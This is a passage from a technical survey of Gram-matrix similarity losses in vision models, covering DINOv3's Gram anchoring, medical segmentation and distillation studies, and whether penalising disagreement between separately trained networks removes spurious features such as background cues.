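A Gram loss of zero means that every pair of items has the same similarity in both networks. For embeddings of equal size, Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the student's embeddings are a rotation of the teacher's, $X=YQ$. If the sizes differ, the same holds after padding the shorter embeddings with zeros.

The loss thus fixes the shape of the cloud of embeddings, including its main directions of variation among the items and how much the items spread along each. It leaves free which coordinates store what. A linear classifier can undo that freedom. If the weights $w$ separate cows from camels on the teacher's embeddings, the weights $Q^\top w$ give identical scores on the student's:

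$$(YQ)(Q^\top w)=Yw$$

A student that matched the teacher perfectly over all images would therefore score the same as the teacher under linear evaluation and store the same spurious features.

That conclusion holds only if the loss includes similarities between different images. Zhang and colleagues compare only patches within one image, as DINOv3 does, and their proof applies to each image separately. The loss would still be zero if each image's embeddings were rotated differently. Patches of a cow in one photograph would have similar embeddings, but these need not be similar to the embeddings of cow patches in another photograph. Other parts of the training objective have to keep the embeddings of different images comparable.

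In practice, training doesn't reduce the difference between the two similarity matrices to zero. Zhang and colleagues show that the student's main directions still stay close to the teacher's if the remaining difference is small relative to the gap between the amounts of variation explained by the last direction kept and the next one. When those amounts are nearly equal, the result no longer guarantees that the directions are close.

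They also relate the Gram loss to pointwise matching. For embeddings of length one,

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\lVert XX^\top-YY^\top\rVert_F^2\le\frac{4}{N}\lVert X-Y\rVert_F^2$$

A small pointwise loss therefore guarantees a small Gram loss. As with ReLIC's penalty, the converse is false.

The extra freedom helps when the student already has useful embeddings. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Flux, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, to produce very large pictures, using the separately trained segmentation model SAM 2 as the teacher. They scored the results by gFID, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Fine-tuning without a teacher gave 39.49, and adding the Gram loss to the generator gave 38.82. Pointwise matching gave 55.24 at a weight of 0.1 and 274.81 at a weight of 1. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is slight, and pointwise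 matching might have worked better at an even lower weight, but the experiment suggests that forcing one network to match another's coordinates can make its output much worse. In these runs, a learned projection layer sat between the generator and the loss, so the generator's features could differ from the teacher's by more than a rotation.

### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

DINOv3 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and produces an embedding for each patch and one for the whole image. The largest version has 6.7 billion parameters, and Siméoni and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 billion images, mostly from public Instagram posts. Its main loss terms train a student network to match the outputs of a moving-average teacher, for both whole images and patches. Another term spreads the embeddings of different images apart.

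As training continued, the encoder got better at classifying whole images but worse at tasks that need an answer for each part of an image. Accuracy on ImageNet rose throughout the first million iterations, while accuracy at segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, declined after about 200,000 and ended below its early level. Siméoni and colleagues traced the decline to changes in the similarities between patches. After 200,000 iterations, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact region. By 600,000, many irrelevant patches were also similar to it.

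Over the same period, the patch embeddings grew more similar to the embedding of the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that the image-level loss gradually dominates the patch-level one. This resembles a partial collapse within each image, although the encoder still distinguishes different images well.

Gram anchoring uses an early checkpoint of the moving-average network as its teacher, usually the one saved after 200,000 iterations, when the patch similarities were still good. The student and the Gram teacher process the same image, and the loss compares their matrices of cosine similarities between patches. The loss applies only to the large crops. Because it compares only similarities, the patch embeddings can keep changing as long as the similarities between them stay the same, so the encoder can retain what it has learned since the checkpoint.

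The loss requires running a third network at every step, in addition to the student and its usual teacher. To save computation, Siméoni and colleagues switch the loss on only after one million iterations, when the patch similarities are already badly degraded. They found that this still repairs the similarities, and that switching it on after 200,000 iterations prevents the damage. They then replace the Gram teacher every 10,000 iterations with the current moving-average network, by then partly repaired.

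In a stronger version, the Gram teacher receives the image at twice the usual resolution. Siméoni and colleagues then shrink the teacher's grid of patch embeddings to the student's size, which smooths out irregular patches. The table compares the encoder before Gram anchoring with the two versions after 70,000 further iterations. The segmentation scores are the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions in ADE20k and VOC, two collections of annotated scenes.

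| | ImageNet, linear evaluation | ObjectNet | Segmentation, ADE20k | Segmentation, VOC | Depth error, NYU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88.2 | 77.6 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 0.307 |
| Gram anchoring | 88.0 | 78.2 | 53.6 | 85.5 | 0.285 |
| With high-resolution teacher | 88.0 | 77.9 | 55.7 | 86.7 | 0.281 |

Most of the repair happened within 10,000 iterations, as the similarity maps recovered and segmentation improved. The patch-level training loss also began to fall faster, while the image-level loss hardly changed, which fits the idea that Gram anchoring acts on local structure.

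The early checkpoint contributes less than the description of the method suggests. Siméoni and colleagues also tested the high-resolution version with a Gram teacher from iteration 1,000,000, whose patch similarities had already degraded. This teacher still raised the ADE20k score from 50.3 to 54.9, compared with 55.7 for the teacher from iteration 200,000. About 85% of the gain therefore did not depend on using an early checkpoint. Much of it probably comes from doubling the resolution and smoothing the result. A teacher from iteration 100,000 did as well on ADE20k as the one from iteration 200,000.

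Siméoni and colleagues used the loss again when they adapted the encoder to larger images, and report that without it the encoder performed significantly worse on segmentation and similar tasks. They did not need it to distil the large encoder into smaller ones, which kept their patch-level structure when trained with a fixed teacher.

Gram anchoring is meant to preserve local structure, not to remove spurious features. Its teacher comes from the same run as the student, so it was trained on the same kind of data and could equally have learned to associate cows with grass. Even if the patch similarity matrix clearly separates cow from pasture, a classifier could still rely on either. Accuracy on ObjectNet, a test of out-of-distribution classification, improved by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Even that gain may come from the 70,000 extra iterations, since ObjectNet accuracy rose with longer training.

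**A version built in from the start.** Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, include a similar term throughout training, so they need no separate repair stage. Their method, JEM, has no embedding for the whole image and trains only on patches. To stop all the patches of an image from encoding the same thing, it penalises differences between the student's patch similarities and those in several layers of its moving-average teacher:

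$$\left(\cos(g_k(r_i),g_k(r_j))-\cos(h_{k,i},h_{k,j})\right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the student's embedding of patch *i*, $h_{k,i}$ is the teacher's embedding of the same patch at layer *k*, and $g_k$ is a learned transformation. The transformation lets the student's final embeddings group patches by object as long as the similarities from each chosen layer can still be recovered. Student and teacher receive different, overlapping crops, so the term also compares two views, as ReLIC does.

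At 7 billion parameters, JEM used about a twelfth as much data as DINOv3 and outperformed it at panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. The two methods differ in almost every part of the objective, so this result does not measure the effect of the similarity term.

### Medical scans

In *Consistent View Alignment Improves Foundation Models for 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) tested a Gram loss on head and neck MRI scans with two architectures, the convolutional network ResEnc-L and the transformer Primus-M. They first trained each on 114,570 scans to reconstruct hidden parts of the image. In a second stage, they took two crops of the same scan that overlapped by 40% to 80% and added a loss that compared only the features from the shared region. The teacher network was a moving average of the student, so the two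 were not trained separately.

The table gives the Dice score, another measure of overlap, averaged over four segmentation datasets. These averages are calculated from the published scores. The table also gives accuracy at distinguishing people with autism from controls, averaged over the two classes.

| Network | Added loss | Segmentation | Autism classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResEnc-L | None | 70.5 | 57.3 |
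| ResEnc-L | Pointwise | 70.5 | 60.1 |
| ResEnc-L | Gram | 71.2 | 57.0 |
| Primus-M | None | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| Primus-M | Pointwise | 67.1 | 55.8 |
| Primus-M | Gram | 67.3 | 54.9 |

Vaish and colleagues overstate the difference between the two networks when they conclude that the Gram loss helps the convolutional network consistently and the transformer inconsistently. Compared with reconstruction alone, the convolutional network improved on all four datasets, though by only 0.01 points on one, while the transformer improved on three and dropped 0.03 points on the fourth. Architecture matters more when the Gram loss is compared with a contrastive loss between patches. The Gram loss scored higher on the convolutional network (71.2 to 70.8) but slightly lower on the transformer (67.3 to 67.5).

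Vaish and colleagues also report a substantial drop in classification performance. The convolutional network did perform substantially worse than with the pointwise loss, but hardly worse than with no added loss. They describe training on the autism data as unstable, so differences of a few points may not mean much. The networks with no added loss also skipped the second stage of training, so it is uncertain how much of the segmentation gain comes from the Gram loss itself.

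### Aligning supervised networks to a separately trained teacher

In the medical study and in Gram anchoring, the student and teacher share a training history. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, instead took four networks trained on labels and matched them to DINOv3, which others had trained separately, on different data and without labels. Two of the students were vision transformers and two were ConvNeXts, a type of convolutional network. One of each type was trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and the other was first trained on a larger version with about 21,000.

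Adeli and colleagues trained only the last block of each student, to minimize cross-entropy on ImageNet labels plus ten times the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's matrices of patch similarities. This experiment relied on the loss's ability to compare embeddings of different sizes, since the ConvNeXts produced 1,024 numbers per patch and the teacher produced 768.

Adeli and colleagues wanted to know whether the student networks would divide scenes into objects as people do. In a behavioural test, 72 university students saw photographs with two dots and pressed a button to indicate whether both dots lay on the same object. The test had 1,020 combinations of photograph and dot positions. People took longer when, for example, the dots lay on differently textured parts of one object. For each network, the researchers trained a small classifier to answer the same question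 from the embeddings of the two patches under the dots.

Before alignment, the four students' classification accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 72.2%, compared with 91.9% for DINOv3. The Gram loss raised the students' accuracy by about 8 to 18 percentage points. Patch similarity also became a better predictor of whether two patches belonged to the same object.

Predictions of human reaction times improved as well. Adeli and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual times and divided it by the correlation between two halves of the human participants, so a score of 1 would mean the predictions matched people as well as the two halves matched each other. The two transformers' scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70, and DINOv3 itself scored 0.83.

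As a control, Adeli and colleagues trained the two transformers to match the teacher's embedding of the whole image. The transformers then scored 0.59 and 0.58, no better than before. Adeli and colleagues infer that matching the similarity structure among patches caused the improvement. The control rules out further training and whole-image imitation as explanations, but it gives the student no information about individual patches. They did not test whether matching each patch embedding to the teacher's would have worked equally well.

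The transformers gained more than the ConvNeXts on every measure. Adeli and colleagues suggest that self-attention, which compares patches with one another, makes it easier to reproduce a matrix of pairwise similarities. But the teacher was also a transformer, and training only the last block may limit the two architectures differently. A ConvNeXt that Siméoni and colleagues distilled from DINOv3 reached 86.7% on the two-dot question, so convolutional networks can learn this structure.

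Students fine-tuned with the Gram loss were as accurate on ImageNet as students given the same fine-tuning without it. They became better at telling an object from its surroundings but no better at naming the object in ordinary test images. Adeli and colleagues did not test them on objects in unusual surroundings, where a clearer separation might matter more.

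## What separate training adds, and when agreement removes a spurious feature

Adeli and colleagues trained their students to copy the similarity structure of a separately trained teacher. The same loss could instead be used to remove spurious features from both networks. Suppose two networks are trained separately on photographs of cows and camels. Both learn to recognise the animals, but one also relies on the ground and the other on the weather. Their similarity matrices then match in the structure that comes from the animals and differ in everything else. Penalising the difference should therefore weaken the spurious features and preserve the core feature.

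If this works, it could reduce reliance on features that ReLIC's augmentations don't change, such as the ground. Comparing two separately trained networks requires no augmentation, because the networks already differ in what they happened to learn. ReLIC's target network doesn't differ from the online network in this way, because it is a moving average of it.

The argument has four premises:

1. Both networks learn the core feature.
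2. They learn different spurious features.
3. The images used for the comparison include some in which the core and spurious features come apart.
4. Training lowers the penalty by weakening the spurious features and not in some other way.

### A worked example with four photographs

Take the same four photographs as before: a cow on pasture (A), a cow on a beach (B), a camel in the desert (C) and a camel on pasture (D). Suppose that A and C were taken in sunshine and B and D under cloud. Each feature is then a list of four numbers:

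- animal: $c=(1,1,-1,-1)$
- weather: $s=(1,-1,1,-1)$
- ground: $t=(1,-1,-1,1)$

Network 1 embeds photograph *i* as $(c_i,\,w s_i)$ and network 2 embeds it as $(c_i,\,w t_i)$, where *w* measures how strongly each network relies on its spurious feature. The table shows the inner products for every pair of photographs.

| Pair | What they share | Network 1 | Network 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
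| A and B | Animal | $1-w^2$ | $1-w^2$ | 0 |
| C and D | Animal | $1-w^2$ | $1-w^2$ | 0 |
| A and C | Weather | $-1+w^2$ | $-1-w^2$ | $2w^2$ |
| B and D | Weather | $-1+w^2$ | $-1-w^2$ | $2w^2$ |
| A and D | Ground | $-1-w^2$ | $-1+w^2$ | $-2w^2$ |
| B and C | Ground | $-1-w^2$ | $-1+w^2$ | $-2w^2$ |

The similarities differ by $2w^2$ in absolute value for four pairs, and each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the Gram loss is $8\times 4w^4=32w^4$. All of this loss comes from the spurious features and none from the animal, as expected from the argument.

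Because of the fourth power, the penalty shrinks quickly as *w* falls. The loss is 32 at *w* = 1, 2 at *w* = 0.5 and 0.0032 at *w* = 0.1. If relying on the spurious feature lowers the rest of the training objective at a constant rate, the penalty's weight has to rise eightfold to halve the remaining reliance. Some slight reliance on the feature will therefore probably remain after training.

The example also depends on the choice of photographs. If every cow in the batch stood on sunny pasture and every camel on cloudy sand, then *s* and *t* would both equal *c*. The two matrices would be identical and the loss would be zero, however large *w* was. Strong but imperfect correlations also reduce the loss. In a large batch in which ground and weather each match the animal 95% of the time, independently of each other, the loss is only about 34% of what it would be if all the features were uncorrelated.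 The penalty is therefore weakest on data that resemble the training set, the source of the spurious features. Including more cows on beaches would strengthen the penalty, but would require finding such pictures.

### Four ways to reach zero

Weakening the spurious features is only one way to remove the disagreement. Let each network have a weight for every feature, $a$ for the animal, $p$ for the weather and $q$ for the ground, with a subscript for the network. Because the three lists are at right angles to one another, the Gram loss splits into separate parts:

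$$\mathcal{L}=16\left[(a_1^2-a_2^2)^2+(p_1^2-p_2^2)^2+(q_1^2-q_2^2)^2\right]$$

The loss is zero whenever the two networks' weights have the same size for each feature, and at least four kinds of solution meet this condition.

| Solution | Network 1 ($a,p,q$) | Network 2 ($a,p,q$) |
|---|---|---|
| Both drop the spurious features | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Both learn both of them | 1, *w*, *w* | 1, *w*, *w* |
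| Both hold the same one | 1, 0, *w* | 1, 0, *w* |
| Collapse | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The rest of the training objective largely determines which solution the networks learn. A network trained with cross-entropy on the labels "cow" and "camel" can drop both spurious features, because the animal is enough to predict the label. A contrastive loss is less compatible with dropping them, because an encoder that keeps only the animal gives A and B the same embedding. The network then can't do better than chance at telling them apart, so its contrastive loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Encoding either the weather or the ground as well makes all four embeddings different. Unless the augmentations change these features between views, the contrastive loss rewards keeping them, and two networks that learn both are not penalized for it. The argument therefore applies better to networks trained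 on labels than to ordinary contrastive encoders.

The penalty by itself favours a compromise between dropping features and sharing them. If both networks follow the gradient of the Gram loss in very small steps, their weights for the weather change as

$$\frac{dp_1}{dt}=-64\,p_1(p_1^2-p_2^2),\qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt}=64\,p_2(p_1^2-p_2^2)$$

The larger weight shrinks and the smaller one grows, while the product $p_1p_2$ stays constant. Both weights therefore end at the geometric mean of their starting values. If network 1 starts at 1 and network 2 at 0.01, both end at 0.1, a tenfold reduction for network 1 and a tenfold increase for network 2. If they start at 1 and 0.25, both end at 0.5. The feature disappears completely only if one of the weights starts at zero. In this simplified model, separate training helps to the extent that it keeps the product small.

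When both networks start with the same spurious feature at the same strength, the loss is already zero and has no effect. The networks also agree about the animal from the start, so the loss doesn't change the weight on the animal, and collapse would need another cause. Weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights during training, could cause collapse if nothing else in the objective required the embeddings to differ.

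If network 2 is frozen, network 1's weight for the weather falls to zero, because network 2 doesn't use the weather. But network 1's weight for the ground rises from any small starting value until it matches network 2's. Distillation normally works this way, with network 2 as the teacher and network 1 as the student, so the student loses its own spurious feature and acquires the teacher's. A separately trained teacher therefore helps remove a spurious feature only if it has already learned not to use that feature.

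The same calculation applies to core features that only one network has learned. If network 1 recognises camels partly by their feet and network 2 doesn't, the Gram loss treats feet the same way as weather, so the penalty weakens both features.

### Whether separately trained networks learn different spurious features

The easiest premise to test is that spurious features differ between networks, and *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests it directly. It reports experiments on small networks, each trained on artificial data from its own random starting weights. In one dataset, many equally simple features predicted the label, and the networks came to rely on different ones. Each network reached about 75% test accuracy. Combining the predictions of five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and combining ten improved it by about 20%.

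The other dataset had one easy but noisy feature and many harder features with no noise. Every network relied on the noisy feature alone, and they all misclassified the same examples. Combining up to ten of them left accuracy at 75%. Although the networks shared neither weights nor gradients, a penalty on disagreement would have had almost no effect because they already agreed.

In a related experiment, changing the architecture didn't change which feature the networks used. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object, and either half was enough to predict the label. Four well-known image networks, including ResNet-50, all used only the digit. Replacing the digits at random lowered the networks' scores from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.54, where guessing would score 0.50. Replacing the photographs did not change their scores.

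Two networks are therefore likely to learn different spurious features when several are about equally easy to learn, and the same one when it is much easier than the rest. Green pasture is probably one of these much easier features, since any image network can extract colour in its first layers. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) studies how a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, competes with how well it predicts the answer. Nonlinear networks favoured available features more than linear networks did, and depth increased the bias. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports that an easier spurious feature delays the learning of the core one. In its experiments, two-layer networks also retained the spurious feature after learning the core one, so longer training would not necessarily separate two networks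 that began with the same spurious feature.

Some differences in architecture affect which spurious features a network learns. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes images of digits with a white patch in the left corner if the digit is even and the right corner if it is odd. A network that processes each part of the image separately and ignores its position can't use the patch, whereas a fully connected network learns it and fails when the patch moves. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that fully connected networks could learn one small pattern from fewer than 100 examples, while ResNets couldn't learn small patterns at all. Networks of similar design but different size were about equally susceptible. To get two networks with different spurious features, it is therefore better to vary the type of network or the training data, because a new random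 seed or a larger model may change little.

Studies of real images mostly measure shared errors, which are an indirect sign of shared features. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two networks are right or wrong together with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of ResNet-34 networks separately on CIFAR-10. The networks were about 94.7% accurate, with a kappa of 52%. On the usual definition of kappa, this means that each network also misclassified about 55% of the images that the other got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 5%. They also cite earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, in which separately trained convolutional networks shared more errors with each other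 than people did.

Shared errors don't prove that the networks share a spurious feature, because some pictures are blurred, mislabelled or hard. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the embeddings of many separately trained networks into a common space and scored how similarly the networks represented each picture. Agreement was high for typical, uncluttered examples of a class and low for ambiguous or unusual ones. Convolutional networks disagreed among themselves on the same pictures as transformers did, while networks with random weights showed a largely unrelated pattern.

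This partly supports the argument, because a cow on a beach is an unusual picture, so disagreement may well be greatest on the pictures that expose a spurious feature. After alignment, the average correlation between each supervised image network and the others was only 0.35 to 0.53, so a penalty would have plenty of disagreement to reduce. But much of that disagreement may concern clutter and odd camera angles, and reducing it would not make a network rely less on the ground.

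### Convergence between large networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that capable networks are converging on the same representation of the world, whatever their architecture, training data or objective. In its main experiment, language models that predicted text better were also more similar to image networks in which items from a set of captioned pictures they represented as close together. If the hypothesis is right, separate training will add less as networks improve.

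The paper gives three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work when a network has to solve many tasks, larger networks come closer to the best available solution, and networks tend to find simple solutions. This last tendency also explains why small networks share easy spurious features, so a feature that networks share isn't necessarily a core feature.

The paper's mathematical model makes this problem clearer. It proves that, in an idealised world, certain contrastive learners all reach the same similarities:

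$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction compares how often two observations occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose that 45 of 50 cows and 5 of 50 camels stand on pasture and the rest stand on sand. If we treat animals and kinds of ground as observations, the logarithm of the fraction is 0.59 for cow and pasture and −1.61 for cow and sand. A perfect learner of this kind therefore places cows near pasture. Two such learners would produce the same similarities, so the Gram loss between them would be zero even though both had learned the spurious correlation.

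Researchers dispute whether real networks converge this far. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. In wide networks, chance similarity is high because the embeddings have many dimensions relative to the number of examples. Deep networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the most similar pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one network's examples many times, recording the similarity that remained, and measuring how far the real score exceeded it.

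Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA, which compares whole centred Gram matrices, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to one another but not on the distances between them.

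In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level for the best pair of layers grows with the number of dimensions that a network effectively uses, so subtracting it penalises larger models more. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They regard convergence of the whole similarity structure as an open question.

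Other replies concern what the networks have in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement about relations between items from agreement about distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may be due to chance or spurious correlations.

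The distinction between neighbours and distances matters for the Gram loss, which compares the similarities themselves. Shi and colleagues prove for a small theoretical model that, given enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives rank all distances in the same order but still differ in the distances. The Gram loss between such networks would be positive even if neither had a spurious feature that the other lacked, so it would penalise a harmless difference. Shi and colleagues caution that real networks contradicted several of their theoretical predictions. Still, two partners with the same objective would avoid this source of disagreement.

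Agreement can also come from the images without any learning. Two photographs of green fields have similar pixels, so almost any network gives them similar embeddings in its early layers. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two copies of a ResNet-18 and added different heavy random noise to every weight of each. On 20 images, the linear CKA between the copies' first layers was 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and its fine-tuned version.

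Their correction estimates how much of each similarity matrix the similarity of the raw inputs explains, and subtracts that part:

$$\tilde{K}=K-\hat{\alpha}K_0$$

Here $K$ is a network's similarity matrix, $K_0$ is the inputs' similarity matrix, and $\hat{\alpha}$ is a regression coefficient. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72. A low Gram loss between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same thing.

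The correction would do little to improve the Gram loss as a training objective. The loss takes the difference between the two matrices, so if the inputs explain equal amounts of both, the subtracted parts cancel. Similarity that both networks share because of the pixels, such as the similarity between two green fields, never enters the loss.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Distillation experiments test the claim that a frozen partner passes on its spurious features. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) define a mechanism as a feature that a network uses for its predictions. They identify a network's mechanisms by changing one input feature at a time and checking whether the prediction changes.

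Wu and colleagues used images with up to three features that revealed the class: an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture of an object, which they treated as the core feature; a picture of clothing joined to it; and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. Including at least one of these features gave seven possible datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 teacher on each dataset, then distilled each teacher into a ResNet-18 student on every dataset, which gave 49 combinations.

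In ordinary distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. When the box revealed the class in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student used the box to predict the class with nearly 100% accuracy and learned little about the object. This matches the prediction from the four-photograph example for a spurious feature that both models can use.

Students also acquired spurious features that their teachers lacked. If the teacher had learned to use the box and the student's images contained both the box and the clothing, the student could learn to use the clothing. This happened because the box led the teacher to the correct answers, and the clothing also predicted those answers. Matching a teacher's outputs doesn't ensure that the student uses the same features.

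Matching representations had a different effect. Wu and colleagues tried contrastive distillation, which trains the student to match its embedding of an image to the teacher's embedding of that image and not to those of other images. This method strongly suppressed the box when only one model's data contained it, but the box still passed to the student when both models' data did. This is the closest published result to the claim that agreement removes private spurious features and keeps shared ones.

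The suppression came with an accuracy penalty of around 40%. Students trained with contrastive distillation also learned every feature more slowly, and Wu and colleagues stopped all runs after a fixed number of epochs. They expect longer training to restore the accuracy. If it does, the students might also start using the box, since they may have ignored it partly because they had not finished learning.

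A second experiment used strings of bits with an easy rule, the spurious feature, and a hard rule, the core feature. The teachers had learned only the hard rule. Students learned it too, unless the easy rule gave the right answer on every distillation example, in which case they never did. So even with a teacher that has learned only the core feature, the student needs examples on which the two features give different answers, just as the Gram loss needs some images of cows on beaches.

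### Co-training and rewards for disagreement

Co-training, which dates from 1998, trains two predictors on different sets of features from the same examples, such as the pixels of a picture and the text that accompanies it. (The co-training literature calls these sets "views", a word that self-supervised learning uses for altered copies of one image.) The predictors first train on a few labelled examples. Each then labels new examples for the other, and both retrain on the most confident labels.

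According to *Gram-SLD* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the original theory requires each set of features to be sufficient for training a strong predictor and the two sets to be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the class, one set doesn't help predict the other. Later work found that weaker conditions are enough, for example two strong predictors that depend on each other only slightly.

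Agreement between two predictors is stronger evidence that a label is right when their errors are independent. Suppose two predictors choose between "cow" and "camel" and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the examples and both are wrong on 1%, so only 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they always make the same errors, 10% of those labels are wrong. Two predictors that both rely on the ground will confidently agree that a cow on a beach is a camel, and the mistake then enters the training set. Penalising differences between similarity matrices has the same weakness, because agreement is informative only if the networks could have disagreed.

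For this reason, Wang and colleagues use a Gram loss that pushes two object detectors apart. Their loss is the reciprocal of the mean squared difference between the detectors' Gram matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{apart}}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}(G_1,G_2)}$$

The reversed loss is very large when the detectors' Gram matrices are nearly equal and almost flat once they differ substantially, so it has little effect on detectors that are already different enough. The detectors share most of their layers, and their Gram matrices compare features within an image, not images with one another. On a collection of kitchen scenes with 5% of the labels, the full procedure raised one detector's score from 79.8% to 83.8%, compared with 84.7% for training on all the labels. This gain comes from the whole procedure, including the automatic labelling, so it does not show how much the reversed loss contributed.

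Wald and colleagues tested a reward for disagreement more directly. They trained one ResNet-34, froze it, and trained a second to classify images while making its middle layers as hard as possible to predict from the first network's. The targeted layers became almost completely dissimilar. Kappa fell from 52% to between 44% and 46%, so the networks still shared nearly half of their errors. The second network was at most 0.4 points less accurate than with ordinary training, and the pair's combined accuracy rose from 95.4% to between 95.5% and 95.7%.

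These results suggest that similarity structure is only loosely connected to predictions, at least in the middle layers, because a very large change in representation changed few of the errors. A penalty in the other direction may also affect a network's reliance on spurious features less than the change in its similarity matrix suggests. Wald and colleagues did not establish which features the second network had learned.

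Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, train each new network on features that the earlier ones did not use. The combined networks were much more robust to random noise in the input. DivDis and Agree to Disagree, two methods from 2022, similarly train several predictors to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing on unlabelled data. If the ground and the animal both explain the labels, one predictor may use the ground and another the animal. Someone then has to identify which predictor uses which feature, for instance by testing them on a few labelled images of cows on beaches.

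Penalising and rewarding disagreement look like opposite policies, but each suits a different starting point.

| What the networks have learned | Penalising differences | Rewarding differences |
|---|---|---|
| Each relies on its own spurious feature | Weakens the features, or spreads them to both networks | Keeps the features apart |
| Both rely on the same spurious feature | Has no effect | Pushes one network towards other features |
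| Only one has learned a particular core feature | Weakens the feature, or spreads it to both networks | Keeps the feature in one network |

A researcher could also first reward differences between the networks until they rely on different spurious features, then penalise the differences that remain. Both networks would have to keep the core feature during the first stage, because the later penalty preserves only what they share. Training both networks on labels might achieve this, but a network can also fit the labels using spurious features alone.

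### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained two networks separately, penalised the difference between their similarity matrices, and measured whether a known spurious feature became weaker. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) is similar in that it trains a student and a teacher in parallel to avoid spurious correlations, but it compares how strongly each network's output depends on its activations rather than how similar its representations of two images are.

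Wu and colleagues' images would suit such a test. One network could train on images in which the box reveals the class and the other on images in which the clothing does, with the object informative in both. The Gram loss would then compare the networks on images where box, clothing and object vary independently. In a control run, both networks would train on images in which the box reveals the class. If the argument is right, the Gram loss should reduce reliance on the box in the first run but not in the control. The experimenters should also measure whether the network trained on clothing begins to respond to the box, because the loss could fall as easily when both networks respond to the box as when neither does.

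## Results against standard prediction losses

Losses that compare two views of an image have a much longer experimental record than losses that compare separately trained networks. Mitrovic and colleagues tested ReLIC on ImageNet and Atari video games in 2020, and Tomasev and colleagues tested ReLICv2 on ImageNet and many other image collections in 2022. Nearly all the image results are for a ResNet-50 under linear evaluation. Much larger encoders have since scored higher, but these comparisons still help show what the invariance penalty adds.

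### The contrastive loss alone

Without a target network, ReLIC reached 70.3% on ImageNet, one point more than SimCLR's 69.3%. Adding a target network raised ReLIC by another 4.5 points, to 74.8%. BYOL, which also has a target network but uses a pointwise invariance term and no negatives, reached 74.3%.

ReLIC's lead over SimCLR is wider on unusual images. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Its usual score, the mean corruption error, compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network:

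$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the network misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity *s*. AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3 | 18.3 | 87.5 |
| ReLIC without target network | 70.3 | 22.6 | 76.4 |
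| BYOL | 74.3 | 23.0 | 72.3 |
| ReLIC with target network | 74.8 | 23.8 | 70.8 |

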